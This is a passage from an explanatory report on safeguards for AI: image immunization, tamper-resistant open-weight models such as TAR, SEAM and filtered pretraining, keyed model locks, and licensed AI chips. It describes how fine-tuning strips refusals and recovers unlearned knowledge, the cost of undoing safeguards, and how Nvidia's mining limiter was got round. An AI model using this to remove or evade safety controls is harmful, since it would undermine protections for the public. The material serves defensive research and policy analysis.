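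Artists' use of other protections is indirect evidence of how they might respond to a tool like Glaze. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that many were extremely concerned about AI, yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone. A separate check of more than 1,100 artists' websites found that most used hosting services that don't let them edit the file. Among artists who could edit it, fewer than 17% used it to turn AI crawlers away. Worried people evidently don't always take precautions, but this doesn't show whether a tool like Glaze makes them less careful. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024), a study of artists online, warns against linking artists' choices to the release of particular tools without a thorough statistical analysis.

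This criticism probably applies less to working artists than to private individuals. Madigan, an expert quoted by Fast Company Middle East, says that artists can't practically keep their work offline because their livelihoods depend on being seen there. Most of them would post anyway, so using Glaze takes some time and reduces image quality but seldom leads them to take a new risk. A teenager deciding whether to make an account public has a real choice, and a promise of protection could persuade them to make it public when keeping it private would be safer.

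### A person with 500 photos online

Even a perturbation that nobody could remove would protect only the pictures that carry it. If a woman has 500 photos online and posted 450 of them before she began immunizing new ones, perfect protection on the other 50 would still leave those 450 unprotected.

Someone who wants to edit a photo of her needs only one. If he picks at random, he has a 90% chance of getting an unprotected photo. If he tries three, the chance that all three are protected is

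(50 ÷ 500) × (49 ÷ 499) × (48 ÷ 498) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Someone who wants to train a model on her face might need four photos, and a random four will all be unprotected about 66% of the time. He doesn't have to choose at random either. Once he notices that her recent photos give bad results, he can use the older ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a face recognition company can do this for everyone at once, by collecting only photos posted before the first protective tools came out.

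Protecting new photos helps her only slowly. If she posts 50 a year and immunizes them all, half of her online photos will be protected after eight years. She could also replace the old ones, but would have to replace 400 of the 450 to bring the unprotected share down to 10%. Even then, friends, archives and data collectors may have copies of the originals. For these cases, *BlurGuard* suggests safeguards in the editing models themselves, such as blocking unverified users.

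Glaze did well in its designers' tests even when an artist had altered only some of their works, but those tests assumed that the forger would train on a mix of altered and unaltered works. A forger who knows when the artist began using Glaze can train only on earlier works. Altering every image is realistic mainly for people who have few images online already, such as a child whose parents alter every photo before posting it.

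### What PhotoGuard's designers asked for

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people's only real hope against face recognition was a law restricting its use. PhotoGuard's designers were more optimistic about altering images, but they did not think photo owners could protect themselves alone. Their paper proposed that model developers offer immunization and ensure that old perturbations keep working on new models.

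In *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Salman asked developers to do more. Their software could add perturbations to users' images automatically, though they would need to invest in making these robust. Automatic immunization would mean the woman with 500 photos didn't have to protect each new one herself, but it would not protect copies of the old ones.

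In the same article, Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote both the face recognition critique and the study of ten artists, welcomed the idea of involving developers. He warned that the protection would have to withstand motivated people with better models, and called this a hard open problem. Salman also said lawmakers should consider requiring companies to protect users' data from this kind of manipulation.

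## Models trained to resist harmful retraining

Like the owner of a photo, the publisher of an open-weight model can't change the copies that other people hold. But the publisher controls all of the model's training before release. Several research groups have used that control to look for weights that do useful work well but are hard to retrain for a harmful purpose.

### Cost as the measure of resistance

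No known method makes harmful retraining impossible, because someone with enough data and computing power can undo any safeguard in the weights. Tamper resistance is therefore a measure of how much data, computing power and skill it takes to restore a blocked capability. The upper limit is what it takes to build the capability from scratch. If retraining takes more than that, a misuser does better to start without the published model.

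Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, define two ways to measure how much of a head start a published model gives a misuser. One holds the amount of data fixed. Let M(θ, n) be the best score on the harmful task that a misuser can reach by fine-tuning the weights θ on n examples, and let θ_r be random weights that have never been through training. The head start is

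M(θ, n) − M(θ_r, n).

The other holds the score fixed. If C(θ, p) is the computing it takes to reach the score p, the head start is

C(θ_r, p) − C(θ, p).

An ideally blocked model gives no head start on the harmful task and a large one on useful tasks.

Refusal training does very badly by this standard because it leaves the capability in the weights. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) mentions a case in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune.

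Unlearning is meant to remove the capability itself, but the removal may be easy to reverse. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested a well-known unlearning method on a language model with 8 billion parameters. The method cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 70.5% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. After retraining, accuracy averaged 64.9%, so most of the knowledge had either survived or was very easy to relearn.

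### Task blocking

Unlearning methods usually aim at what a model can do on the day of release. Task blocking aims at what it can do after a misuser has retrained it, and trains the model to adapt poorly to a chosen harmful task and normally to others. Henderson and colleagues call the result a self-destructing model. Their software runs one training loop inside another:

1. Take the current weights θ and choose one of several ways to fine-tune them.
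2. In the inner loop, play the misuser. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps, and keep the weights θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_K that each step produces.
3. Measure the error L_h of each of those copies on the harmful task, and the error L_d of the original on the useful task.
4. In the outer loop, adjust the starting weights θ so that L_d falls and the average L_h of the copies rises.
5. Throw the copies away and repeat.

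In symbols, the software looks for the starting weights θ that

minimise L_d(θ) − (1/K) · [L_h(θ₁) + L_h(θ₂) + … + L_h(θ_K)].

Each θ_k depends on θ because the imitated misuser starts from θ, so the search favours starting points from which harmful fine-tuning gets stuck. The software also tunes the imitated misuser's learning rate and the model's final layer to make the harmful training succeed, so the imitated misuser improves over time.

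If the harmful task has only two possible answers, a model trained to do badly at it can learn to always give the wrong one. Anyone who reverses its answers then has a perfect classifier. Henderson and colleagues prevent this by letting the simulated misuser make the best possible correction to the answers before the software measures the error.

The researchers tested task blocking on short professional biographies. The useful task was to identify a person's profession. The harmful task was to identify their gender, which stood in for a government's attempt to pick out members of a minority. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model learned the gender task from ten examples. They trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, for 50,000 rounds of the two loops.

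The test then gave a misuser 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings. Whatever the amount of data, the blocked model identified gender about as badly as a model with random weights, and it still identified professions well. An older method, which removes gender information from the model without imitating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect. Imitating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to protect against a misuser who took up to 1,000.

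That result is clear, but the case was easy because the model was tiny, the designers knew the one harmful task in advance, and they trained the model directly on the useful task. A publisher also needs examples of a harmful task to block it, which for weapons means collecting dangerous material in one place. Henderson and colleagues raise this problem and warn that people may trust the mechanism too much.

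### TAR and RepNoise

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is Tamirisa and colleagues' attempt to make the two loops work on a modern language model. It starts from a model that has already been through unlearning, and its inner loop imitates 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning on varied data. It looks for weights θ that

minimise λ₁ · (average of L_TR after an imitated attack on θ) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

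where L_retain keeps the model's ordinary abilities close to what they were, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

The main change is in L_TR. Henderson and colleagues reward a high error for the misuser. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on the larger model, the error rose sharply in the first few imitated steps and then fell again, so a misuser only had to keep training. TAR instead rewards uncertainty, measured by how evenly the model spreads its guesses about the next word of a hazardous text after the imitated attack. With this goal, the imitated misuser eventually failed at every step.

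The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The retraining column is an average over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Hazardous subject | Undefended model | TAR at release | TAR after retraining | Other subjects, undefended | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
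| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR protects far better than ordinary unlearning, but it lowers accuracy on everything else by about 11 percentage points. That loss affects every legitimate user, which makes it a severe case of the misuse-use trade-off. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at preventing the recovery of unlearned knowledge. After retraining, a TAR model still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary refusal-trained model.

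RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and others published in the same year, trains the model without imitating a misuser. It makes the model's internal representation of a harmful question and answer look like random noise at every layer, so fine-tuning should have nothing to build on. In the original tests, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

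Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both defences on the models that their designers had released, using only the kinds of attack that the designers said the defences could withstand. Chance variation between training runs was enough for some attacks to succeed, and other small changes to the test also made a large difference. Qi and colleagues report that TAR was originally claimed to resist as many as 5,000 steps. The current version of the TAR paper, which cites the retest, gives a figure in the hundreds.

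Qi and colleagues think the methods may still make misuse harder in some cases. They want designers to state exactly what a defence has withstood, in the way that safes are rated. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes the rating to mean that burglars can't open it.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

RepNoise and TAR try to stop harmful training from working. SEAM, the method of Wang and colleagues, lets it proceed but makes it damage the whole model. Every batch of training examples pushes the weights in some direction. Let g_a be the direction in which harmful examples push them, and g_b the direction for harmless ones. SEAM adds the term

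cos(g_a, g_b)

to the quantity that training minimises. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree and −1 when they are opposite, so training drives them apart. A step towards harmful skill is then also a step away from general competence. A second term makes the model worse at harmful answers to begin with, so that a misuser needs more steps and does more damage on the way. A third preserves refusals.

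SEAM barely reduced the general performance of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, at release. With SEAM, the model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% without it, and learned useful new tasks about as well as before. Under the most intense harmful retraining, the average fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness rating exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main test achieved both.

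In another test, Wang and colleagues did find a compromise by their own definition. They trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and then retrained the model on seven different ones. After the gentlest retraining, the model had a harmfulness rating of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. The compromise was narrow, since the undefended model's harmfulness rating reached 27.1%, but it suggests that the trap is weaker for harms its designers did not include. They tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and left very large models and more specialised attacks to later work.

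Honest users could also trigger this defence by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a SEAM model on a dataset that happens to contain some harmful text might wreck the model without knowing why. The test results are reassuring, though. When harmful data made up a fifth of an otherwise harmless dataset, the general score stayed at 50.8% and the harmfulness rating rose only to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

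*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a related defence that uses deception. When someone strips out a model's refusals, the model gives decoy answers rather than losing its abilities, and the misuser can't tell which answers to believe. The tests cover models from 9 to 122 billion parameters, a much more realistic range.

Image generators need this kind of protection at least as much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. IMMA, a 2024 method by Zheng and Yeh, applies the two loops to such generators. The inner loop simulates fine-tuning the generator on, for example, one artist's pictures, and the outer loop changes the generator so that this fine-tuning works badly. Anti-DreamBooth aims for a similar result by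 altering the photos. IMMA also protects people who never altered their photos, but only against misuse of the generator it was applied to, and older unprotected generators remain available.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods work on a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the material before training started. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to biological threats:

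1. A simple search checks every document against a list of specialist terms. More than 90% of documents contain too few of them to matter, and pass.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and decides which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search caught, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The filtered models did no worse in other subjects, whereas TAR and most unlearning methods lower performance there.

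The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. It is still far below the maximum possible resistance, where retraining would take as much data as training from scratch. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many.

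O'Brien and colleagues also report that filtering cannot stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it later. If a user puts the information in the prompt, or a search tool fetches it, the model can use it to answer questions. Other safeguards helped, but none that they tested worked against a misuser who both retrained the model and supplied the information. It is not known how much a filtered model given this information would help on a real project. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and that nobody has tested whether the same is true of large models.

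According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets a very narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. It may be unsuitable for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show that a model with no knowledge of a subject won't necessarily learn it slowly. This challenges the intuitive explanation for Deep Ignorance's success. One of their examples is a model with only two weights, a and b. It answers a · b · x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is x.

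- With a = 0 and b = 1, the model always answers 0, so it knows nothing. One ordinary training step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the model is perfect.
- With a = 0 and b = 0, it also always answers 0. But a small change to either weight alone leaves the answer at 0, so ordinary training has no direction to follow and the model never learns.

The two models have equally little knowledge and behave identically, but only one of them learns, and it does so immediately. How fast a model learns depends on how its weights are arranged, which its knowledge at release doesn't determine.

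Rosati and colleagues then showed that this matters for the Deep Ignorance models. In short runs of 293 training steps, the filtered model normally reached 58.5% on the questions it was training on, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. A version of the filtered model that gave the same answers before training reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

Their evidence doesn't quite support that. On questions held back from training, the equivalent version of the filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so some of the advantage may have survived. Each figure comes from only three runs, and 293 steps is a small part of the 10,000 in the original test. The figures do show that we can't infer a model's resistance to retraining from its ignorance alone. Rosati and colleagues themselves say that filtering can still be useful.

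### What happened when outsiders tested many models

Designers of these defences have each chosen their own attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models used published defences, including TAR. For each combination of model and tampering, the software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes retrained models that agree to everything but are too damaged to help anyone.

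The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering pushed the score above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12. But before any tampering, the model trained with TAR scored 0.18 on a test of general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

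*TamperBench* measures whether models refuse, so its results reveal little about filtered models, which might agree to help but be unable to. It also didn't test SEAM or RepNoise. But its findings fit those of Casper and colleagues, who compared designers' claims with the results of outside tests. Designers often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more. In outside tests, the best defences applied after training last for several hundred steps. *TamperTest*, another testing tool, tracks a model throughout retraining instead of only before and after, which should make it easier to see when a defence fails.

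A defence against retraining may also fail to block easier ways to misuse a model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that people can misuse some of these protected models without retraining them.

### Whether a higher cost means less misuse

Retraining steps are a convenient unit for researchers, but they don't measure the money, time and effort a misuser would need. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost of the 10,000 steps that Deep Ignorance withstood at about $200.

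The price also falls every year. The essay takes two rates from the research group Epoch. Computing hardware gives about 1.4 times as much for the same money each year, and with better algorithms included, the combined gain is about 4.2 times. Suppose a publisher wants the cost of undoing a safeguard to stay above $10,000 for three years. The cost today would have to be

- $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 if only hardware improves, or
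- $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000 if algorithms improve as well.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because some algorithmic gains come from new model designs, which don't make an old model cheaper to retrain. But $200 is less than a hundredth of even the first figure. Larger models cost more to retrain per step, but they also tend to learn from fewer examples, and the essay found no published measurements of which effect is larger.

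How much this matters depends on who the misuser is. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, so $200 is no obstacle. Not knowing how to retrain a model, or not having suitable data, might stop a novice, and the evidence for the defences is strongest in such cases. Hossain and colleagues also ran a much weaker attack, with few steps and little harmful data. Against it, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though only to 0.41 on another. The same defence failed against the full-strength attack. A novice who retrains a SEAM model clumsily may likewise end up with a broken model and not know why.

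The skill barrier is weakening, however. The essay argues that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for someone who wants to misuse a model, and that once they can, money will be the only barrier left. Data may be a more lasting obstacle, although Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how much of one.

A well-funded group can hire people with the necessary skill. Someone planning to make a biological weapon also has to pay for a laboratory, materials and staff, and according to the essay, an extra $10,000 for software is unlikely to deter them. Undoing a safeguard for $200 would use 0.02% of a $1 million budget, and undoing one a hundred times as expensive would still use only 2%. Tamper resistance would have to come much closer to the ceiling to change this group's plans.

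A state can often afford to train a comparable model from scratch. If so, even the best possible tamper resistance only prevents it from saving money by retraining an existing model. A state also has experts who may not need the model's help.

Making harmful retraining harder therefore most plausibly reduces misuse by people with little skill and little determination. This large group includes most of those who make fake nude images or run small frauds, but few of those who could cause a catastrophe, which is the danger that TAR and Deep Ignorance are meant to address.

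The case for these methods is stronger against accidental loss of safeguards. *TamperBench* found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A company that adapts a model for customer service isn't trying to remove its safeguards, so modest resistance may be enough to preserve them.

### One altered copy

In practice, one person can do the retraining and publish the altered model, whereas the argument so far has assumed that each misuser has to do it. If undoing a safeguard costs $200 and 1,000 people download the altered model, the cost is 20 cents per person. At $1 million, it would be $1,000 per person. Novices who download the model need neither the skill nor the data for retraining, so resistance to retraining no longer stops the group it seemed to stop best. Protection then depends on whether anyone who can afford the retraining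 is also willing to share the result.

Many people retrain models to remove their refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Hosting sites can struggle to find and remove such models reliably.

The outlook is probably better for models whose training data was filtered to leave out dangerous knowledge. Many people want a model that never refuses, and they can get one by removing its refusals. A filtered model altered in this way will agree to help with a virus, but it will still have very little knowledge of viruses. Restoring that knowledge takes someone who specifically wants it and has the data. A terrorist group that restored it would have good reason to keep the result to itself. Filtering therefore rules out most of the people who would otherwise publish a dangerous model while pursuing something else.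 Still, if even one person publishes a copy with the knowledge restored, it will remain available permanently.

If a rival publisher releases an equally capable model without filtering, a misuser will use that model, just as they would use an altered copy of the first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months and spread across borders. One careful publisher therefore protects the public only until a less careful one catches up.

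### Testing before release

A publisher can't recall a model after release, so it should test beforehand how easily someone could make the model harmful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such tests as necessary. The tester retrains the model as a misuser would and measures the most dangerous resulting version, because testing the published version gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

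Few developers report training models to resist harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten open-weight language models, each from a different organisation, chosen in October 2025 from the year's most downloaded. For six models, they found mentions of removing unsafe data in some form, although in some cases this meant data used late in training. They found no mention of training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for its gpt-oss models, in a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

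Developers may have run tests that they didn't describe, and newer models may be better documented. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from public reports. The reason may be partly commercial, since Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models. They suggest releasing a model in stages, first to a small group and then more widely, so that the developer can still change course if a test or an early user finds something dangerous.

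## Models and chips that work only with permission

A publisher who can't recall a model after release can try to lock it beforehand. A locked model is meant to be about as accurate as an ordinary model when the user supplies the right secret key, and close to useless when the key is wrong or missing. Some researchers and governments want something similar for AI chips, which would need a renewable licence to run at full speed.

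Locks that stop a model from working without permission are still rare. Shi and colleagues found far more work on watermarks and other ways to prove who owns a stolen model than on ways to make it useless.

### Training a model to need a key

An obvious design would use an accurate network, an inaccurate one, and a third that looks for the key and chooses between them. A thief could then keep the accurate network and throw the other two away. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, avoid this by training a single network to do both jobs. Their method, M-LOCK, works on image classifiers, and the key is a small pattern of bright pixels that the user adds to each picture:

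1. Split the training pictures into two halves.
2. Add the pattern to one half and keep the correct labels.
3. Leave the other half unmarked and give those pictures wrong labels.
4. Train one ordinary network on everything.

The owner can then distribute the model freely and sell the pattern. Ren and colleagues tried three kinds of wrong label: the same label for every unmarked picture, the next category in the list, and a random category. The table gives accuracy for one of their two patterns, first with the key and then without it.

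| Pictures | Ordinary model | Same wrong label | Next category | Random category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten categories) | 89.8% | 89.5% / 10.2% | 89.9% / 1.5% | 90.4% / 8.1% |
| German traffic signs (over 40 categories) | 98.2% | 86.3% / 6.3% | 87.0% / 2.0% | 96.3% / 49.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the lock barely reduces accuracy for authorised users. The lowest score without a key, 1.5%, probably marks the weakest lock. That model's answers are nearly always off by one category, so anyone who notices the pattern can correct them. A model that gives the same answer for every picture scores about 10%, because that answer is right for a tenth of the pictures, but its output reveals nothing about which pictures those are.

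The locks worked less well on traffic signs. Two of them lowered accuracy for paying users by 11 or 12 percentage points, which is a lot for a system that reads road signs. The third lowered it by only 2 points, but the model was still right about half the time without a key. Random labels give the network no consistent wrong answer to learn, so what it learned from the marked pictures probably carried over to the unmarked ones.

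The pattern is also easy to see, so a single marked picture reveals it. Ren and colleagues suggest hiding it better or tying it to a device, for example by putting a custom scratch texture on the lens of a camera that identifies vehicles. The model would then work only with pictures from that camera.

### A text prompt as the key

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, use a key that changes the whole picture. The owner picks a secret prompt, such as "with oil pastel", and has an AI image editor G apply it to 95% of the training pictures. Each edited picture is a blend,

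x′ = (1 − γ) · x + γ · G(x, prompt),

where γ sets how much of the edit shows. These pictures keep their correct labels. The remaining 5% stay unedited, and the owner labels them all as belonging to a new, meaningless category. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model recognises a cat in oil pastel and fails on an ordinary photo of one. A customer unlocks it by running each new picture through the same editor with the same prompt and settings.

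Across five sets of pictures and four pre-trained models, average accuracy was 94% without a lock. With a lock, it fell to about 6% on ordinary pictures and rose to 92% on pictures with the key. Painting styles worked better as keys than added objects, such as a baseball in the background. Accuracy without the key was 3% for styles and 9% for objects. The lock was weaker on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the locked models still scored 0.62 and 0.70 without the key, compared with 0.83 with it.

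A key made of ordinary words is also easier to guess than a random password. Gao and colleagues tested attacks by someone who knew the editor but not the prompt. On pet photos, guesses that only roughly matched a style key still gave 63% accuracy on average, about two-thirds of the model's normal performance. When the owner also added a secret component to the editor, accuracy fell to 6%. It rose again to 37% when an AI model guessed the prompt from ten leaked edited pictures.

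### Locking a finished model

Both methods require training, which is expensive to repeat for every customer and can change a model in ways nobody notices. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, edit a few weights directly instead. They add two parts to a finished model:

- The detector is a unit with random weights. Ordinary pictures barely activate it, for the same reason that an unrelated photo barely moved the toy encoder described earlier: the many small contributions mostly cancel. The owner computes a small patch for which they all add up, and that patch is the key.
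- The disruptor replaces a set of constants b in the model's last layer with random noise n.

If r is the detector's response to a picture and R is its response to the key, the altered layer adds

n + (b − n) · r ÷ R.

Without the key, r is about 0 and the layer adds noise. With the key, r equals R, the noise cancels, and the layer adds b as it did before. Deleting the detector doesn't help a thief, because the noise then stays permanently.

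Sutton and colleagues tested this on two widely used image classifiers and two object detectors. The unlocked models performed close to the originals in nearly all cases, with some loss on one object detector. The owner can also give every customer a different key. For two random key detectors in d dimensions, the probability that their similarity exceeds θ is below e^(−dθ²/2), where θ = 1 means they are identical. With d = 1,000 and θ = 0.3, that is about 3 in 10²⁰, so two customers' keys are very unlikely to be similar by chance.

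Researchers have built similar locks for language models. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes one that returns a dummy response to any query without a valid key.

### A leaked key, a stolen copy and a malicious customer

All of these locks restrict use to people who hold the key, but they can't distinguish good purposes from bad ones because the purpose isn't an input. If two customers submit the same picture x with the same valid key k, the output f(x, k) is the same for both, whatever they plan to do with it.

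Locks are best suited to protecting stolen copies. Someone who takes the weights from a camera or a contractor's server but lacks the key gets a model that mostly fails. How long this lasts depends on the lock's tamper resistance, since a thief with enough correctly labelled data could try to train the errors away. Gao and colleagues argue that this is hard without the owner's private data. Sutton and colleagues expect their lock to survive ordinary fine-tuning, but retraining aimed specifically at removing the lock is a harder test.

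Locks offer much less protection once a key leaks. Sutton and colleagues say they can't guarantee security in that case. Separate keys limit the damage, because a leak exposes only one customer's version and unusual activity may show whose key leaked. The owner can also send customers a model with a new lock, but someone who already has the old copy and its key can keep using them.

Two methods try to protect hosted language models against leaked credentials. *Identity Lock* (2025) requires the user to include a secret wake word in a request, so a leaked account key isn't enough unless the wake word leaks too. *Locket* (2025) uses no shared secrets, so customers have no password to pass around. Instead, the provider checks what each client has paid for and adds components that make the model refuse everything else. The underlying model is not locked, so a thief who took its weights would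 have all of its abilities.

A malicious customer who has paid and holds a valid key gets full performance. For example, an employee at an advertising agency that licenses a locked image editor could use it to make a fake nude picture of a colleague. The lock would work as designed and have no effect on the misuse. An identity check before the sale might deter some people, and a contract could let the owner sue afterwards, but neither is part of the lock.

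Locks also don't suit models that are meant for everyone. If a publisher releases the key with the weights, anyone can use the model for anything, but if it withholds the key, the model is no longer open in any useful sense.

### Chips that need a licence

Proposals to put locks in chips favour licences that expire over permanent keys, so that the issuer can refuse to renew the licence of a customer who turns out to be dangerous.

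Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are a good place to apply control because they are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and because only a few companies make the advanced ones. The options they suggest studying include chips that a regulator could disable remotely and a requirement that several parties consent to very risky training runs. They warn that a badly built remote off switch could itself become a target.

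Later work has filled in the details. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that act as temporary passwords for a set amount of computing, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) examines how such a system might fail. In outline, a renewal would work like this:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.
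2. The chip's owner sends the number to the licensing body.
3. If the body agrees to renew, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that contains the number and a limit, such as a date or a number of operations.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs at full speed until it reaches the limit. Then it stops or slows down.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a signal telling it to stop. An expiring licence avoids this problem because an owner who blocks messages also blocks the renewal, and the chip shuts down when the licence runs out.

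*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its performance, so a training run that normally takes 100 days would take about 27 years. The paper compares the scheme to a product Intel already sells, which unlocks processor features for a fee, so the basic idea is commercially realistic. Timing is a bigger problem, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer still to replace the ones already in use, which have no such lock.

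*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using licences as a "pause button" for the most compute-intensive AI development. A national regulator or treaty body would set quotas of operations and could stop renewing them. Chips could count operations in firmware (the low-level software that runs them) or in hardware, which would be more robust but take longer to build.

### What Congress has proposed

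American lawmakers have so far concentrated on locating chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

The most detailed text on remote disabling is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed addition to the defence bill. It would require exported AI chips to have, within a year, a mechanism for checking whether someone had illegally diverted them, which could be as simple as regular inspections of the data centre. The amendment specifies that nothing in it directs the government to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not ban such mechanisms either, and it orders later studies of ways to prevent unauthorised use. But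 under the basic requirement, a smuggled chip would keep working after officials learned of the smuggling.

Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether even tracking chips is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says that staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the US defence bill, released in December 2026, includes the act.

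### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold millions of chips designed to slow down when they detect a particular use. In early 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. In February, the company launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, while games ran normally.

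The limiter on that card lasted less than a month in its original form. In March, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver, the software that operates the card, without the full restriction. In May, it released new versions of several other cards with an improved limiter. By August, mining programs had recovered about 70% of the normal speed on those cards, and in May 2022 one company offered software that restored full speed on most of them. The limiter lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

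A chip company can therefore detect one kind of work and slow it down without affecting its other customers. But such a restriction can fail quickly when thousands of people have a financial reason to get round it, and a mistake by the company may be enough to defeat it. Nvidia couldn't recall the faulty driver from people who had saved a copy.

Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining differs from controls on AI chips in two large ways. Ethereum mining was a single, fixed procedure that looked quite different from a game, so it was about as easy to recognise as a forbidden workload could be. Forbidden workloads on an AI chip would be harder to recognise. But the limiter didn't depend on a licence that somebody had to renew, and Nvidia sold the cards to anonymous consumers. Most advanced AI chips go to large data centres, which inspectors can visit and which have contracts and reputations to lose.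 The limiter's quick failure is therefore strong evidence against software that recognises workloads, and weaker evidence against licences built into hardware.

### A central switch is a target and a power

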